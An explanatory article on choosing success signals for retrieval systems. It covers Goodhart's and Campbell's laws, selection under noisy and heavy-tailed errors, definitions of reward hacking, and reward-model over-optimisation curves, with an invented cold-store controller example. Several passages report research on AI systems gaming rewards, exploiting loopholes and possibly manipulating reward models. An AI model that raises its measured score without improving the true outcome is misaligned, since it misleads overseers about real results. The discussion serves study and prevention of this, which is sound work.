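# Choosing success signals for retrieval systems, and how optimising against them fails

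## Retrieval systems, success signals and proxies

An information retrieval system takes a query and picks items from a collection that should help with it. The collection may hold web pages, source code, or notes that a program stored earlier. Web search is the most familiar example, but a good deal of retrieval now happens unseen, inside assistants that look things up before they answer. Operators want to know whether retrieval worked, but the evidence often arrives late and is hard to collect. If someone searches for how to repair a machine, for example, the real test may be whether it keeps running for months afterwards. Operators therefore record something easier to observe, such as a click or a closed support ticket, and treat it as showing that retrieval worked. This recorded quantity is called a success signal. Problems start when people or a training procedure optimise for the signal,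 because there are usually ways to raise it without making retrieval more helpful.

### From query to answer

The retriever selects items by scoring each one for the query and returning the highest scorers in order, often ten of them. BM25, an old method that engineers still use, scores an item by the words it shares with the query, with rare words counting for more. A dense retriever uses a neural network to turn the query *q* and each item *d* into lists of numbers, e(q) and e(d), and scores the pair by how similar the lists are: s(q, d) = sim(e(q), e(d)), where sim is typically a dot product or a cosine. This lets it match "keeps rebooting" to "unexpected restart", which have no words in common. To train a dense retriever, engineers adjust the network until good pairs score above bad ones. They usually use a success signal to decide which pairs are good.

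The ranked list then goes to a reader, which may be a person or a language model. A person skims the titles, opens one or two results and perhaps searches again with other words. A language model that answers once cannot search again. A program runs the user's question as the query and pastes the top passages into the model's input, and the model writes its answer from those. A search agent is a language model that searches repeatedly, opens documents and then answers or acts.

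*Learning to Retrieve from Agent Trajectories* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of an agent asked which station merged with Immaculate Heart Radio in 2017. The agent searches, gets ten results as short snippets, and opens one about a company named Relevant Radio because it might contain the merger date. It finds the announcement there and, after several more rounds, answers with a station in Kentucky. A trajectory is the record of such a run, with its queries, results, opened documents, reasoning and final answer.

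In their experiments, the agent saw only the first 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a result until it opened the document. Runs that ended in a correct answer averaged about 12 searches and three to four opened documents, compared with about 35 searches and seven opened documents for runs that ended in a wrong answer. The agent can therefore send the retriever dozens of queries for one user question, none of them written by the user, and a verdict on the final answer gives little information about any single query.

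### One fault and six signals

Suppose a company that makes cold-store controllers gives its engineers an assistant that searches the manuals and source code for passages that help them fix faults. The true outcome is what the operator wants to happen, whether or not anyone can record it. In this case, the operator wants the fault to be fixed and stay fixed.

An engineer opens a ticket about a controller that has restarted itself every night since software update 4.2. She asks her assistant, a search agent, why. It sends a query to the retriever and gets ten passages back.

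The company may already have a signal. Months earlier, it paid two senior engineers to go through sample queries and mark the passages relevant to each one. These marks are called relevance labels. Suppose this query was in the sample, and three of the ten passages have the label. One is a manual chapter on the watchdog timer, a circuit that restarts the controller when its program stops responding. Another is the source file that sets the timer's length. The last, ranked seventh, is a release note that mentions in passing that update 4.2 no longer deletes old log files.

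The assistant opens the chapter and the source file, and the software logs both events. The assistant never opens the release note. It answers that a nightly job takes longer than the ten seconds the timer allows and recommends lengthening the timer to sixty, citing the two documents it opened. The engineer changes the line and links to the manual chapter in her description of the change, so both she and the assistant have now cited it. The company's automated tests pass on the new code. After two quiet nights, she closes the ticket.

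Seven weeks later the restarts resume. The undeleted logs have grown so large that the nightly job that reads them takes more than a minute.

All six signals were favourable: documents were labelled relevant, opened, cited by the assistant and cited by the engineer, the test passed, and the ticket was closed. The watchdog chapter contributed to all six, but it led the engineer to treat a symptom. The release note received only a relevance label, although it had the highest document utility, which is how much a retrieved document changes the chance of the true outcome. This case is contrived. On most tickets, a passed test and a closed ticket will accompany a real repair, which is why people record them.

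The signals also differ in timing and in how easily they can be traced to a passage. Labelling or opening a passage gives an immediate signal about that passage. A closed ticket is closer to what the company wants, but it comes days later and reflects the whole episode, including the engineer's own skill, so it is much harder to trace back to a passage.

All six are proxies, measurable stand-ins for the true outcome. In the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), Oliver Braganza, a neuroscientist who studies how such measures fail, explains that people use a proxy because they cannot perfectly assess the goal itself. He thinks proxies are unavoidable because decisions nearly always rest on incomplete information; an examiner, for example, can't look into a student's head. Waiting seven weeks before counting a repair would have let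 the cold-store company catch this one, but no finite wait establishes that a fault will stay fixed. Zhou and colleagues likewise call opened documents "imperfect proxies of relevance", because the agent picks what to open from a snippet and may find the document useless once it has read it.

### Reporting, choosing and training

How good a proxy has to be depends on how the operator uses it. Reporting is the least demanding use. If the company publishes the monthly share of tickets closed after a search, and nobody changes the retriever in response, the proxy only has to track the true outcome reasonably well on ordinary traffic.

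The signal needs to be more reliable when the company uses it to choose between versions. If the company tries twenty configurations of the retriever and ships the one with the highest closing rate, some of that version's score may come from whatever the signal wrongly rewards. A flaw that did little harm in a monthly report can now determine which retriever every engineer uses.

Training optimises hardest against a signal, because the signal shapes the retriever itself. Zhou and colleagues built their training data largely from the documents an agent opened, discarding some that the agent's later reasoning showed to be unhelpful. They trained on the resulting 91,713 query-document pairs twice in batches of 32, which amounts to roughly 5,700 updates to the network, each aimed at ranking such documents higher. If a catchy opening line makes an agent more likely to open a passage, the retriever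 can learn to favour passages with such lines.

Training on a proxy can work. With the retriever trained this way, one agent's success rate rose from 52.7% to 68.0% on 300 questions like those in the training data, and from 17.8% to 23.7% on 830 harder questions from another benchmark. A language model judged whether each answer matched the known correct one, and the same model had helped select the training examples, so the retriever could in principle have picked up the judge's quirks. But the harder benchmark also lists the documents that contain the evidence, and the rate at which the agent's searches found them rose from 49.2% to 60.7%. That figure doesn't depend on the judge, so the improvement in retrieval looks real.

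In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) explain that a metric can improve a system until people use it "to such an extent that further optimization is ineffective or harmful". Reporting a signal usually puts the least pressure on it, choosing between versions puts more, and training puts the most. But a monthly report that sets a team's bonus may put more pressure on a signal than a choice between two versions does.

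In practice, teams tend to collect a signal for reporting and later use it to choose between systems. For example, a team might start counting closed tickets for a report, then use the count to compare two retrievers because it is already available. Somebody may have once checked the count and found that nine in ten closed tickets were real repairs, but that was before anyone was optimising for it.

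### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, ran into this problem with the money supply. Around 1970 he helped estimate an equation for how much money the British public would want to hold, given incomes and interest rates. It fitted past data well. The Bank used this result as one argument for ending its direct controls on bank lending, since a stable equation would let it steer the quantity of money through interest rates alone. The controls ended in 1971. Over the next two years, lending and broad money (which includes interest-bearing deposits) grew far faster than the equation predicted. Goodhart recalls in *Whither Now?* (1997) that the equation broke down within a couple of years of being estimated.

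Critics blamed loose monetary policy, but Goodhart puts much of the blame on the change of rules. It encouraged banks to compete for deposits by paying more interest, until some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. He had also noticed that similar equations were failing in most developed countries, and that the worst failure was almost always in the equation for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

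That observation became what he calls a "jocular footnote" in a paper for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, which he later reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). As Manheim and Garrabrant word it, a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The claim is about a relationship between quantities, which can break down without anyone cheating. British banks were responding to new rules, not trying to fool anyone about the money supply, and an equation estimated under the old rules stopped holding. Broad money still had some value as a measure, because its surge and fall came before a surge and fall in inflation. This left British monetarists more convinced that it was the number to watch.

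The version most people quote is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the auditing of British universities, and restates a point Keith Hoskin had made the year before in an essay on accountability. Strathern observed that the auditors were examining the universities' provision for education more than the students' education. She argued that the audit procedures had become ends in themselves, which endangered the work under audit.

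Strathern's sentence drops Goodhart's "tend to", which makes it too strong if taken literally. Braganza says in the University of Bonn interview that pressure on a proxy does not necessarily make it useless, and the retriever trained on opened documents is an example. Goodhart's law is better read as a tendency for a measure to lose its link with the goal once someone makes it a target.

Donald Campbell, an American social scientist who worked on evaluating public programmes, had reached a similar view, and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, thinks Campbell reached it first. Campbell's law is that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police force solves. Under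 pressure to raise it, some forces left complaints unrecorded until they had solved them. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick also described burglars who got lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which, he believed, they hadn't committed. The pressure to raise the clearance rate therefore made the figure inaccurate and the courts' sentencing less just.

Manheim distinguishes Campbell's concern, which was people exploiting a metric, from Goodhart's, which was an inference that breaks when the rules change. Both problems can occur in a retrieval system. Engineers with a quota of closed tickets can close them early, which is Campbell's case. Goodhart's case can arise without anyone cheating. A newly trained retriever can fill the list with passages that agents open and then discard, so that opening a passage no longer indicates usefulness as it did under the old retriever.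 In this field, "gaming" covers both deliberate exploitation and the same result produced by training, where the signal goes up and the true outcome does not improve.

### Inaccurate from the start, or made inaccurate

Some signals are poor from the start, while others become poor once people optimise for them, as Goodhart's law describes. Manheim separates specifying a metric that is close to the goal from stopping people from exploiting the gap that remains. In one of his examples, people's reports of their own diet are easy to collect but inaccurate, whether or not anyone has set a target for them. In another, a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and then announces marks for asking questions. The teacher may be right about the original pattern, but the announcement makes questions a worse signal of learning because students now ask them for the marks.

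The cold-store company could have either problem with its closed tickets. Suppose its software closes any ticket after fourteen days of silence. From the first day, some closed tickets will be for faults that have not been repaired. The company can estimate how many with an audit sample, a random set of cases in which someone puts in more effort to establish the true outcome, here by ringing the customer two months later. If a fifth of closed tickets are for unrepaired faults, and that share stays constant, the company can discount its figures accordingly and keep using them.

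Suppose the company now introduces a bonus for closed tickets. Engineers begin closing tickets after the first quiet night and opening new ones when the fault returns. The closing rate rises, but so does the share of closed tickets whose fault remains, to a third and then to half. A discount for these tickets worked out in spring is therefore wrong by autumn. A widening gap between closed tickets and lasting repairs doesn't prove that the bonus caused it, because a signal can also become less accurate when conditions change. If the company launched a more troublesome controller in the same months, repairs would have failed more often even without a bonus. Data from a site that got the new controller but no bonus would help to separate the two effects.

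Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, model a predictor that is fitted to clean data and then used to score people, who alter the characteristics it relies on at a known cost to themselves. For some forms of that cost, they derive a predictor that resists manipulation. During training, they judge each candidate predictor on the data as people would have altered them if that candidate had been in use. The cold-store company would face the same situation if product teams started stuffing their manuals with fault codes to get them retrieved. To apply the remedy, though, the company would have to know what the stuffing costs those teams, and operators seldom know this.

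## Why a signal gets worse when a system is optimised against it

Product teams stuffing their manuals with fault codes is only one way a signal can lose its link with the true outcome. Manheim and Garrabrant group these ways into four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

### Four mechanisms

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the cold-store company tests its twenty retriever configurations on a few hundred tickets each, the winner is probably better than average, but it probably also drew an easy batch of tickets, so its closing rate will tend to drop once it goes into service. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, because selecting high scores also selects the errors that raise them. It is also the easiest to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, recommends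 "just use Bayes", since anyone who knows how noisy a signal is can work out how much to discount a high score.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which anyone checked the signal. Among ordinary manual pages, a page that repeats more words of the query may well be more useful. But the page that repeats the most may be an index of every fault code the company has issued, which explains none of them. Sometimes the true relationship is curved and only looks straight over the range people have observed. In other cases a different process takes over past some point, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design limit. Because the change can be sudden, it is harder to anticipate than noise.

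Causal Goodhart occurs when an operator raises a signal that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. Suppose a company finds in its logs that engineers who open more documents repair more faults, because careful engineers do more of both. If the company then makes the assistant open every result automatically, the count of opened documents rises but repairs do not. The correlation would still have helped the company predict which engineers repair the most faults, but it gave no reason to expect that opening more documents would lead to more repairs.

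Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own goals, such as product teams that want their manuals retrieved. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this case to Campbell's law. They add the cobra effect, in which the operator's own incentive creates the problem. It is named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras for the reward. Similarly, if the company pays engineers for each closed ticket, some may open tickets for trivial faults just to close them.

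Several mechanisms often operate at once. Manheim and Garrabrant classify them using simple models but do not survey how common each one is.

### Picking the best of many

The effect of noise alone is simple enough to calculate exactly. Let U be the true value of a candidate, such as one configuration of a retriever, and let X be its measured signal. Suppose U follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and X = U + error, where the error is an independent draw from the same distribution. The correlation between X and U is 0.71. The operator measures a set of candidates and keeps the one with the highest X.

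The variances of independent quantities add, so X has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.414. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, according to the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, so the highest X averages 1.414 × 2.51 = 3.55. U and the error have the same variance, so on average each accounts for half of any given X, and the chosen candidate's true value averages 1.77. With 10,000 candidates, the highest X averages 5.45 and the chosen candidate's true value averages 2.72.

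Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When U and the error are independent and normal with mean zero, the expected true value of a candidate with signal x is

E[U | X = x] = x · Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(error)).

If the error had three times the variance of U, the operator would get a quarter of what the signal promised.

The signal overstates the gain by a growing amount, but U still rises. An operator whose signal has only this kind of error should keep choosing the highest score and expect the true value to be half that score. Choosing by true value would have yielded 2.51 from 100 candidates and 3.85 from 10,000, so the noise in the signal reduces the attainable gain by 29% in both cases.

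The signal also becomes less informative among the leading candidates. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that, with normal distributions, the correlation between signal and goal falls towards zero as selection gets stricter, even while the expected goal keeps rising. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. It can mislead an operator who checks the signal only on the top few candidates, because the correlation there may be close to zero even though the signal was effective in selecting them.

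### Heavy-tailed errors

The result changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is extreme, not because both are fairly large. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, the candidate with the top score nearly always has an extreme error, and its true value is about the same as a random candidate's.

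Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a version of this. If the error is independent of U and its tail is sufficiently heavier than U's, the expected U of candidates above a threshold returns to the plain average as the threshold rises. The signal can then rise indefinitely with no gain in U, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. If the error's tail is thin enough and U has no upper limit, the expected U grows without limit.

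*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models a true value that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a signal whose error has a power-law tail, a common heavy-tailed shape. As selection on the signal gets stricter, the expected true value first rises and then drops sharply back to where it started. With an exponential error, which has a thinner tail, it levels off instead.

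They also estimate how selective an operator can be before power-law errors dominate. If the correlation between signal and goal is ρ, the limit is roughly the top √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates. That is the top 49% at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% at 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normal and the correlation is 0.99, their corresponding formula allows selection down to about one in 50 billion before the correlation fades. But the stricter power-law limits assume that the true value is bounded. When they also gave the true value a power-law tail, the decline in one computed example began only at about one in four million, while the formula above put the limit near one in 256.

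A retriever that returns ten passages from a collection of a million keeps only one in 100,000 for each query, so the tails of its scoring errors could matter a great deal. Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the scores from two reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. One model's scores for 16,000 short texts written by a chat model were close to normally distributed. That model's results on random strings were less clear, but the overall evidence pointed to light tails. Kwa and colleagues note that light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them. A retriever scores passages, not chat answers, so it would need its own test.

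Some success signals cannot have heavy tails because they are bounded. A closing rate, for example, lies between 0 and 1. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out their catastrophic case. Clicks and reading time have no natural limit. But a bounded signal can still fail if whatever raises it also does harm.

### When raising the signal lowers the true value

Return to the example with normal errors, and suppose that one configuration in a thousand has a flaw that adds 6 to its signal and takes 2 from its true value. It might rank short "restart and close the ticket" notices above everything else. All the other configurations are as before, and a random pick still has a true value of about 0. The expected results for the chosen configuration are:

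| Candidates tried | Signal, no flaw | True value, no flaw | Signal, rare flaw | True value, rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 5.8 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 8.1 | −0.9 |

The flaw is almost invisible in ordinary data because it lowers the correlation between signal and true value only from 0.71 to 0.69. A batch of 100 contains a flawed configuration about one time in ten, but a batch of 10,000 contains about ten of them, and one of those nearly always has the highest signal and is chosen. The signal then looks better than ever, although the chosen configuration is worse than one picked at random.

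El-Mhamdi and Hoang got a similar result in a simulation without planting a flaw. A simple recommender keeps adjusting what it shows a user, whose stated preference drifts towards whatever they have already seen. The measure used to tune the recommender underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. Yet the version that scored highest on the measure had a true satisfaction score of 986, while the best version reached 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer this as suggestive, not as evidence that real systems behave this way. Retrieval has the same kind of feedback if engineers learn to ask for the documents they are usually shown, and a test on old queries would not detect it.

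Majka and El-Mhamdi classify such outcomes by what happens to the true value as selection becomes extreme:

| Form | True value under extreme selection | Conditions that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rises to its maximum, and the signal stays informative | Heavy-tailed true value, light-tailed error |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum, although the correlation fades | True value and error both normal, with the true value varying more |
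| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Light-tailed true value, independent heavy-tailed error |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest where the true value is lowest |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had defined "strong" differently from the table, using it for any negative correlation among the top candidates. Their power-law case, in which the true value falls back to its average, counts as strong under their definition but weak under the table's.

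The strong form depends on a link between the error and the true value. In the example Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse, large errors tend to occur with low true values, so selecting for a high signal drives the true value towards zero, its minimum. A thinner tail on the error makes the true value fall faster in this example, but it helps when the error is independent of the true value.

Independence is therefore a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues rely on it in their theorems about selecting by threshold, but they expect real errors to violate it. A retrieval system could easily violate it too. A passage that leaves out the exceptions may be quicker to read and easier to cite than one that covers them. If so, the omission raises the passage's score while making it less helpful.

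### Signals that cannot mislead

A more cautious operator might want a signal that could never point the wrong way, however the search proceeds. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. A policy is a rule for acting, such as a way of choosing which passages to return. Let J₁(π) be the average signal that policy π earns and J₂(π) its average true value. The signal is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

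J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no such pair exists, the signal is unhackable. Moving to a policy that scores higher on the signal may then leave the true value unchanged, but can't reduce it.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because the robot earns more by cleaning the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner. A reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom is unhackable. It leaves out only the kitchen, which is worth no more than either rewarded room, so the robot can never earn more by switching to rooms that are worth less to the owner.

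The requirement becomes much harder to meet when policies can involve chance. Suppose that on every 100 tickets, retriever A leads to 40 closed tickets and 40 lasting repairs, B to 60 closed tickets and 50 repairs, and C to 70 of each. Both measures rank C first, B second and A last. A policy that sends each ticket to A or C on the toss of a coin would average 55 closed tickets and 55 repairs. B closes more tickets than this policy but repairs fewer faults, so the number of closed tickets is a hackable signal.

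Skalse and colleagues prove that when every randomised policy is allowed, a signal is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true value does or gives them all the same score. The signal and the true value are both average rewards, so each is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. Changing the policy can shift these frequencies slightly in almost any direction, and unless the two sets of weights agree, some shift raises one sum and lowers the other.

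Skalse and colleagues prove that some informative unhackable signal exists for any finite set of policies, and a team comparing twenty fixed retrievers has a finite set. But to confirm that the closing rate is such a signal, the team would have to know how all twenty retrievers rank on lasting repairs, and then it could choose a retriever without the closing rate.

A signal can fail this definition and still do no harm in use. It fails if any misleading pair of policies exists, even if a search would never move from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues describe the definition as conservative. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who optimised hand-made proxies in nine settings and found reward hacking in five. In the other four, optimising an imperfect proxy apparently did not lead to reward hacking.

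*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" and proposes another. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a signal is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the retriever now in service, but the policy that scores best on the signal has a lower true reward than the reference. This is closer to what an operator needs to know, which is whether optimising would leave the system worse than it is today. A good correlation doesn't rule this out. The signal with the rare flaw had a correlation of 0.69, yet its highest scorers were worse than a random pick.

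### Over-optimisation curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how the true quality of a language model's answers changes as the model is optimised for a higher score from a reward model. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used most of them to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a small model's score and tracked the gold model's score as the measure of true quality.

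They optimised against the small reward model in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, as in the calculation above. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that it writes higher-scoring answers. For both, the team measured how far the distribution of answers had moved from the original, using a distance d equal to the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 1.9 for n = 100 and only 2.9 for n = 10,000.

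The gold score R followed two simple formulas:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each reward model, with separate values for each method. With both methods, the gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the small model's score keeps rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score well when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

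In the earlier example with normal errors, U is about 0.93 to 0.95 times d for all three batch sizes, so U is almost linear in d and β is close to zero. Independent normal noise therefore can't explain a peak. Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in the initial slope to regressional Goodhart and most of β to extremal Goodhart, which occurs when the language model starts to produce answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For instance, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep scoring them higher after extra length has stopped helping.

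Larger reward models had a smaller β. More training data generally helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Larger language models peaked at about the same distance as smaller ones. Reinforcement learning covered much more distance than best-of-n for the same gain, so d is a poor way to compare the two methods, and a team cannot use the distance at which one peaked as a limit for the other.

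An important limitation of the experiment is that the gold model both labelled the training data and scored the results, so the curves leave out any difference between what labellers choose and what people actually want. A company that trains on closed tickets has that problem too. The curves also come from GPT-3 models given general instructions. The closest evidence on retrieval is a footnote in which Gao and colleagues report visually similar results with WebGPT, a model that browses the web to answer questions.

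Kwa and colleagues explain why the shape of the error matters so much. They prove that the usual penalty on KL divergence gives no guarantee when errors are heavy-tailed, though their tests suggest that at least two reward models avoid the worst case. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, ran 15,247 training episodes in games and simulated control tasks. In their controlled experiments, how often hacking occurred depended on how well the reward matched the true objective. This fits the earlier findings, but the tasks are very different from document search.

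Gao and colleagues (2022) left out adversarial Goodhart because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warned that their curves might break down for stronger models. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has since collected 26 accounts of AI systems doing things their developers did not expect, many of them exploits of a reward or a loophole. It concludes that training on internet-scale data has not removed the problem and can make it worse. The cases were picked for being surprising, so they can't show how often this happens, but they make it unsafe to assume that a modern search agent will follow the smooth curves Gao and colleagues found.

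For retrieval, the general shape of the curve is more useful than the fitted numbers. The retriever trained on opened documents, described earlier, found more of the listed evidence after training than before, but that single comparison can't show whether its performance had already peaked. To find out, the operator would have to measure the true outcome at several stages of training, and do so again when the documents or the users change.

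## Defining the outcome and comparing candidate signals

Before comparing signals, an operator needs to write down the outcome the signals are proxies for. This should include who benefits from the retrieval, what must be true for them afterwards, and when anyone could check whether it is.

A bug at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, illustrates the risk of skipping this step. During one experiment, it gave some users very poor results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Users searched again because the first results hadn't helped, and they clicked more advertisements because these now compared well with the results. Microsoft's executives had set long-term goals for query share and revenue per search, so the bug looked like a success by the obvious short-term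 measures.

To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly number of queries into factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

The number of users cannot show which version in an experiment is better, because the experiment's designers decide how many users see each one. The number of queries per session (a session ends after 30 minutes without activity) should fall when people find answers sooner, but it also falls when they give up. The number of sessions per user should rise when a version is better, because satisfied people come back, and Bing made this measure a key part of its criterion for judging experiments.

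That reasoning works for a search engine that people are free to leave. It doesn't work for the cold-store company, because engineers who search more often this month may just have more broken controllers to fix. The company might instead define success as the customer's controller running for 60 days after the repair without an unexplained restart, with no new fault caused by the repair. This mainly benefits the customer, although the engineer also saves time. A 30-day limit would have missed the restarts in the example, which resumed after seven weeks. Without the condition about new faults, an engineer could meet the target by switching off the watchdog timer, and a controller that stopped responding would then stay that way while the food thawed.

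### From the passage to the repair

The company can then draw the path by which a passage affects the outcome:

passage retrieved → passage opened → diagnosis improved → controller changed → fault stops → fault stays fixed

Of the six signals in the example, only opening a passage is a step on this path. The relevance labels are outside it because the senior engineers assigned them months before the fault occurred. The other four are side effects. The assistant cites passages once it has a diagnosis, and the engineer cites one when she describes her change. The tests run on the changed code, and she closes the ticket when the fault seems to have stopped.

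A side effect of a step can be good evidence that the step took place, but raising the side effect directly leads to causal Goodhart. For example, if the company tells the assistant to cite more passages, its diagnoses stay the same.

*A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (Krishnan, 2025) describes how hard it is to trace a late signal back to the retriever when agents look up records of earlier tasks. Most benchmarks score only whether the agent completes the new task, but an agent can retrieve the right record and then act badly, or retrieve poorly and still succeed. Krishnan therefore tested retrieval separately, using a language model to judge whether each retrieved record was relevant. This made the result easier to trace to the retriever, but it meant relying on a relevance label again instead of the outcome.

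### Seven criteria

In *What Matters in a Measure?* (2024), Thomas, Kazai and colleagues draw on their work on search at Microsoft to discuss how to choose between measures. This section uses seven criteria, mostly adapted from theirs, for choosing a retrieval signal.

Validity is how well a signal follows the true outcome. Netflix once trained a recommender that predicted clicks well but made subscribers no more likely to stay. A signal can even fall as the system gets better. Thomas and colleagues observed that as a search system improves, people trust it with harder queries, so its measured quality may drop.

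A signal is sensitive if a real change in the retriever moves it by more than its ordinary fluctuations. For a time, Bing measured quality on a fresh set of queries each day, and the scores varied so much that they were largely useless for reporting. Yes-or-no outcomes need large samples. To detect a rise in lasting repairs from 70% to 73% at conventional statistical settings, the cold-store company would need about 3,500 tickets for each retriever.

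Coverage means both what share of cases produce the signal and how well those cases represent the rest. A random sample from a search log consists mostly of a few popular queries, which tend to be easy. Outside labellers may not be allowed to read private material such as email, in which case there are no labels to use.

Delay and cost are simpler, although a signal that is cheap to start can be expensive to maintain. Bing, for example, had to recruit and train new labellers when it added a language or region. Traceability is how confidently the operator can link the signal to a particular query or passage.

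Ease of gaming is how far the signal can rise without any improvement in the outcome. Kohavi and colleagues warn against any criterion that a team can beat by doing something "clearly 'wrong'". An operator can check for this by imagining the worst retriever that would still score well. For instance, if the signal is time spent on a page, a retriever could score well by returning unreadable pages.

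The table applies these criteria to the cold-store company. The entries are judgements about an invented case, and another company could reasonably fill it in differently. The last row is the audit sample, in which someone rings the customer after two months.

| Signal | Validity | Sensitivity | Coverage | Delay | Cost | Traceability | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance label | Low to moderate | High, since queries can be rerun | Sampled queries | None once labels exist | High at first | Exact | Low if people label |
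| Passage opened | Low | High | Every search | Seconds | Very low | Exact | High |
| Cited by assistant | Low to moderate | High | Most answers | Seconds | Very low | Names a passage, perhaps an unused one | High |
| Cited by engineer | Moderate | Low, since few cite | Some code changes | Hours or days | Very low | Names a passage | Moderate |
| Test passed | Moderate | Moderate | Code changes with tests | Minutes after the change | Low once tests exist | Weak | Moderate |
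| Ticket closed | Moderate | Low | Nearly every fault | Days | Very low | Weak | High if rewarded |
| Customer rung | High | Low in small samples | Audited faults | Two months | High | Weak | Low |

No row is best in every column, so the company will probably need at least two signals. It could tune the retriever on labels, use closed tickets to choose between versions, and ring enough customers to notice if either signal stops tracking real repairs. Thomas and colleagues also prefer several measures to one, because when measures disagree, a team has to discuss what it is trading away. At a search company, for example, a ranking team may want more clicks while another team wants people to find the answer without clicking.

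### Relevance labels as the baseline

Researchers have compared retrievers using relevance labels since the Cranfield experiments of the 1960s. They use a test collection, which consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of queries, and labels recording which documents are relevant to which queries. Many of the best-known collections come from TREC, an evaluation programme run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Research teams submit ranked lists, and assessors label documents near the top of those lists. Documents that nobody labelled usually count as irrelevant, so a new retriever may get no credit for finding relevant documents that earlier ones missed. But once the labels exist, a team can score a new retriever within minutes on the same queries as the old one.

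A ranking metric turns the labels into a score. Recall at k is the number of relevant documents in the top k results divided by the number in the whole collection. Suppose that for the query about nightly restarts, the retriever ranks the watchdog chapter first, the source file second and the release note seventh, and misses the only other relevant document. Recall at 10 is then 3/4, and recall at 5 is 2/4. *How Important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?* (2025) points out that the number of relevant documents in a large and changing collection is usually unknown, so true recall usually can't be calculated.

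Recall ignores the order of results within the top k. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. With simple yes-or-no labels, a relevant document at rank i earns 1/log₂(i + 1). The metric adds up these credits and divides by the total for a perfect ordering:

- actual list: 1 + 0.631 + 0.333 = 1.964
- perfect list, with all four at the top: 1 + 0.631 + 0.5 + 0.431 = 2.562
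- nDCG at 10: 1.964 / 2.562 = 0.77

nDCG would fall to 0.64 if an update replaced the release note with an irrelevant passage, and to 0.38 if it replaced the watchdog chapter instead. Losing the chapter that misled the engineer would lower nDCG three times as much as losing the note that explained the fault.

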